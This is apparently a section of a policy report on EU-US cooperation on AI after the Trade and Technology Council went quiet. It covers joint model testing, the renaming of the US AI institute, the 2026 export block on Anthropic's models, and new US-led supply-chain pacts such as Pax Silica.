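The clearest official use of the first edition came in NTIA's report on AI accountability of 27 March 2024, a week before the second edition appeared. NTIA wrote that its understanding of "accountability" was closest to the first edition's, and noted that the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, had also endorsed that definition. But it took its definitions of "artificial intelligence" from the American statute, "trustworthy AI" from NIST and "red-teaming" from Biden's order, although the first edition had joint definitions of the last two.

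In its 2025 guidelines on AI systems, the European Commission cites the OECD and an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), but does not mention the shared list. The standard has a formal status that the list lacks, because European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in 2023 and their national members must implement it. refraime.csd.eu's *Glossary*, a European project's guide to AI terms, defines "trustworthy AI" with the EU expert group's three components and leaves out NIST's half of the joint definition.

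The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *AI Glossary* takes a definition of artificial intelligence directly from the EU's AI Act. American and European officials can evidently adopt the same wording without using the Council's list.

These examples do not rule out less public uses, such as in drafting meetings or conversations between the two AI bodies. In April 2026, the European Commission's page for *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* listed no third edition, though a later edition could have appeared elsewhere.

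## What happened to the dialogue and the Council afterwards?

The Council's published record stops in September 2024. It includes no seventh ministerial meeting and no decision to close the Council. The US AI Safety Institute still exists under its third name, but with a different mission and no permanent director. When the EU and the United States resumed high-level talks on AI in 2026, they mainly discussed access to American models and the supply of chips and minerals.

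### The International Network's first meeting

After the July session in Washington, technical cooperation continued in a larger group. On 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election, the Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The US Department of Commerce lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The US institute was the network's first chair.

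The Network had already completed a joint test, which the Leuven statement had not promised. Experts from the American and British institutes and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre led the test of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. They evaluated its general academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and how often it made up facts when it should have relied only on a text it was given.

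They learned more about testing than about Llama from the exercise. Small differences in method could change the results, and so could the techniques testers used to optimise the model. For example, the same model may score differently if one team asks it for a bare answer and another lets it reason first. Governments that want to rely on each other's results have to settle such details beforehand, which is why the Joint Roadmap had called for interoperable tests.

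Meta had already released the model to the public, so the testers did not have to share company secrets. They also did not test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. The exercise was a pilot for a broader one, which the members planned before the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The EU AI Office did not lead this work, probably because it still had few technical staff.

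The Office contributed more on risk assessment. The European Commission says the Office and Britain coordinated a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI. It says assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative and reproducible, and should involve many stakeholders. Reproducibility is the most demanding of these principles, because a second team must be able to repeat the work and reach the same result. Two governments could follow all six principles and still disagree about how much risk is too much.

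The members also agreed on a research agenda for synthetic content, the subject where the July session had made the most progress. Government agencies and foundations pledged more than $11 million for it. The Commerce Department's list of funders includes American, Australian and South Korean agencies but no European ones.

At the same time, the US institute was already taking on more national security work before Trump returned to office. The Commerce Department announced a taskforce, led by the institute, to test models for risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. It included American agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, and one of its aims was to keep adversaries from misusing American technology.

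### The Council goes quiet

In Leuven, the ministers promised to spend the rest of 2024 asking stakeholders about the Council's future. Their deputies repeated this intention at a meeting in September, according to the International Trade Administration. It is unclear what came of it. The European Commission's *Det digitale område i Handels- og Teknologirådet mellem EU og USA*, a Danish version of its page on the Council's digital work, has a timeline that ends with the September meeting and lists no result of the consultation. The Commission generated that document on 31 March 2025.

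Just before the American election, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024) said it was unclear whether the next administration would continue the Council. Secretary of State Blinken had called the Leuven meeting the "capstone". The briefing also noted that Congress had no formal role in approving the Council's results, and that lawmakers might ask whether this limited how long those results would last.

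The Europeans had hoped to keep the Council. Before his confirmation hearing in November 2024, the incoming trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, supported revamping it, Agence Europe reported.

Official websites still describe the Council as if it were active. The European Commission's *Digital in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* called it a forum "fostering cooperation" in July 2026, and the International Trade Administration's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* used similar language in April. Neither page is good evidence that the Council was still meeting, since the Commission's main page on it still named Vestager and Blinken as co-chairs in March 2026, long after both had left office.

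That page's timeline ends with Leuven. The page could be outdated, but a seventh ministerial meeting would normally have produced a joint statement and press coverage in both the EU and the US, so very likely none took place. The Council is better described as dormant than abolished, since both sides' websites still present it as an existing forum.

### The trade framework of August 2025

Trump and von der Leyen instead reached a trade deal directly, at Trump's golf course in Turnberry, Scotland, in late July 2025. The two sides set out the details on 21 August in the 19-point *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (European Commission, 2025). It mentions neither the Council nor AI safety.

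Its references to AI mainly concern purchases. The EU intends to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. The EU also plans to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, to keep sensitive technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

Both sides also commit to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The only specific measures under that heading concern network usage fees, which the EU promises not to introduce, and customs duties on electronic transmissions. The text does not mention the AI Act. American officials could still argue that parts of the Act are an unjustified barrier, and European officials could reply that they never agreed to treat them as one.

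The framework keeps much of the Council's agenda on trade and economic security, including export controls, investment screening and technical standards, but omits the Council's work on evaluating AI.

The framework is not legally binding either, as the German Marshall Fund (2025), an American think tank, pointed out. But both sides had stronger reasons to carry it out than they had to keep the AI promises made in Leuven. The United States would lower its tariffs on European cars once the EU formally proposed legislation to cut its own tariffs. In Leuven, neither side had made any benefit depend on whether the two AI bodies exchanged benchmarks. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BusinessEurope (2026), which represent companies on the two sides, welcomed the framework's implementation and wanted to use the framework as a platform for new cooperation, a role the Council once had.

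### The American institute after 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed inside NIST. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the government shifted its emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation.

In April 2026 the government hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months.

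By November the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general, so the new name does not mean the center deals only with machines that are smarter than people. The head of NIST was also serving as the center's acting director.

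The center had also stopped publishing its research, including its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Some critics fear that officials could alter or suppress the center's inconvenient findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. It needs the money, since its allocation is still $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. But more money would not protect its independence, and outsiders can hardly judge whether anyone has interfered with its findings if it doesn't publish them.

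The lack of published findings also makes a scientific dialogue with Europe harder. The EU AI Office can read a published evaluation without asking permission. If the center does not publish, the Office needs someone in Washington to share the findings privately, which brings back the confidentiality problems of 2024.

Meanwhile, the Office was gaining legal powers. Under the timetable in the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

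The Office therefore depends less on an American partner, because it can question the companies directly. But the threat of fines gives developers more reason to worry about what the American center might tell the Office.

### The dispute over Anthropic's models

In June 2026, US authorities forced Anthropic, an American AI company, to block access to its latest models, Mythos and Fable, over national security concerns. Anthropic and its partners say Mythos can search large amounts of code for unknown security flaws and combine them into an attack. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws. Before the block, the EU had been in talks to get access to Mythos for Enisa, its cybersecurity agency, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*.

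On 17 June, von der Leyen told G7 leaders and technology executives in Evian, France, that the United States and the EU "need to be strong partners in AI". A Commission spokesman said that EU officials, including some from Enisa, would meet Anthropic in San Francisco the next day.

Henna Virkkunen, a Commission executive vice-president, said on 25 June that the EU had also recently held talks in Washington about the restrictions, according to 李's Chinese summary of American press reports, *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系，聚焦监管协调与供应链安全*. The Commerce Department had imposed them through export controls on 12 June, and the models returned on 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

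A working channel between the two AI bodies would have been useful here, because officials faced technical questions about how dangerous the models were and which safeguards would let European defenders use them safely. The American center also belongs to the department that imposed the block. The reports about the talks mention neither the center nor the EU AI Office, but their staff may have been in touch, since calls between technical experts rarely make the news.

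### A new partnership, on American terms

During the same weeks, the United States proposed a one-page draft declaration on an AI partnership with the EU. According to 李, it had three main parts: regulation that favours innovation, cooperation on developing and exporting AI technology, and joint action to encourage investment. It also stressed the physical foundations of AI, including minerals, energy and chip factories.

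The EU countries' ambassadors received a briefing on the draft in late June. Some governments worried that the United States would use the partnership to promote its own AI products in Europe. They had just seen from the block on Anthropic's models how quickly Washington could cut off a technology that Europeans might come to depend on. The Commission was already drafting measures to make Europe more self-sufficient in chips, AI and cloud computing.

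On 25 June a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the EU had joined Pax Silica, an initiative led by the US State Department to secure the supply chains behind AI. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece also joined, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), a Swedish report citing the Financial Times. The members hope to depend less on China for chips, raw materials and energy technology. Sweden and Finland had joined earlier, and the Commission wanted the EU to join as a whole to keep Europe from splitting into separate camps. France had been the main holdout.

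In November, the United States proposed turning Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions and risks to their regulatory autonomy, and that there was a clash over the term "superintelligence". The Council had dealt with terminology through a shared list of terms and had guaranteed regulatory autonomy.

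Ten countries signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration in mid-November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes it as an effort to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Six of the signatories were founding members of the International Network, but the EU was not among the first to sign.

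Europeans worry about the declaration's definitions because they are broad. Its "sensitive technologies" include software, know-how, components and raw materials, and its "critical infrastructure" ranges from ports to digital platforms, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). A government that agrees to protect all of this with the United States could later face American requests in areas it had expected to regulate alone. For now, the declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export restrictions. The State Department proposed five working groups to give it substance, including one on policies that promote innovation and another on technology security.

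The Financial Times expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign later that week. It is unclear whether they did.

The new texts and proposals differ from the Leuven statement mainly in what they mean by making AI secure:

| Text or initiative | Main aims on AI | Work on evaluating models |
|---|---|---|
| Leuven statement, April 2024 | Manage risks, develop common standards, use AI for the public good | Scientific exchange between the two AI bodies |
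| Trade framework, August 2025 | Sell American chips to Europe and keep technology from leaking | None |
| US draft partnership, June 2026 | Favourable regulation, technology exports, investment | None reported |
| Pax Silica, which the EU joined in June 2026 | Secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy | None reported |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Protect sensitive technology and infrastructure | None reported |

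The Council was already working on supply chains in 2024. In the Leuven statement (White House, 2024), the ministers reported that their early-warning system for chip shortages had helped them monitor the markets for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. But the Council was also working on AI safety at the time. The agreements and proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly aim to protect AI technology from rivals and interruptions, and they do little to establish whether a model is safe to use.

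### The argument over common rules

The main American objection to foreign regulation is that it adds cost and delay. Most leading developers are American, and each additional set of rules can force them to repeat tests, write more documents or postpone a release. This concern predates Trump. Biden's Commerce Department hoped that the International Network would help "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". Some members of Congress and companies had also wanted to use the Council to challenge the EU's digital policies, according to the Congressional Research Service. A government that sees AI as a contest with China also has a strategic reason to object to European rules that slow American companies.

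The European case for common safety rules is based on the fact that Europeans and Americans use the same models. In Evian, von der Leyen argued that the two sides rely on each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems, so both benefit if people "can safely use the best AI models". A model that can break into a bank's software in New York can probably do the same in Frankfurt. She was asking for access as much as for safety, and she did not propose a joint rulebook. But the Commission has long considered voluntary technical work insufficient. In its account of the Network's first meeting, it called complementary measures, including regulation, "essential" for addressing the risks of synthetic content.

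The American complaint about a patchwork is reasonable, but it is also a good argument for common tests. If both governments accepted the same evaluation, a developer would only have to run it once. The dialogue could have worked towards common tests without asking the United States to adopt the AI Act.

The block on Anthropic's models also makes it harder to present the dispute as European caution against American openness. The US government considered the models risky enough to restrict them at short notice, so both sides accept that governments need to intervene with some models. They disagree about which government should decide and what evidence it should have to share with the other.
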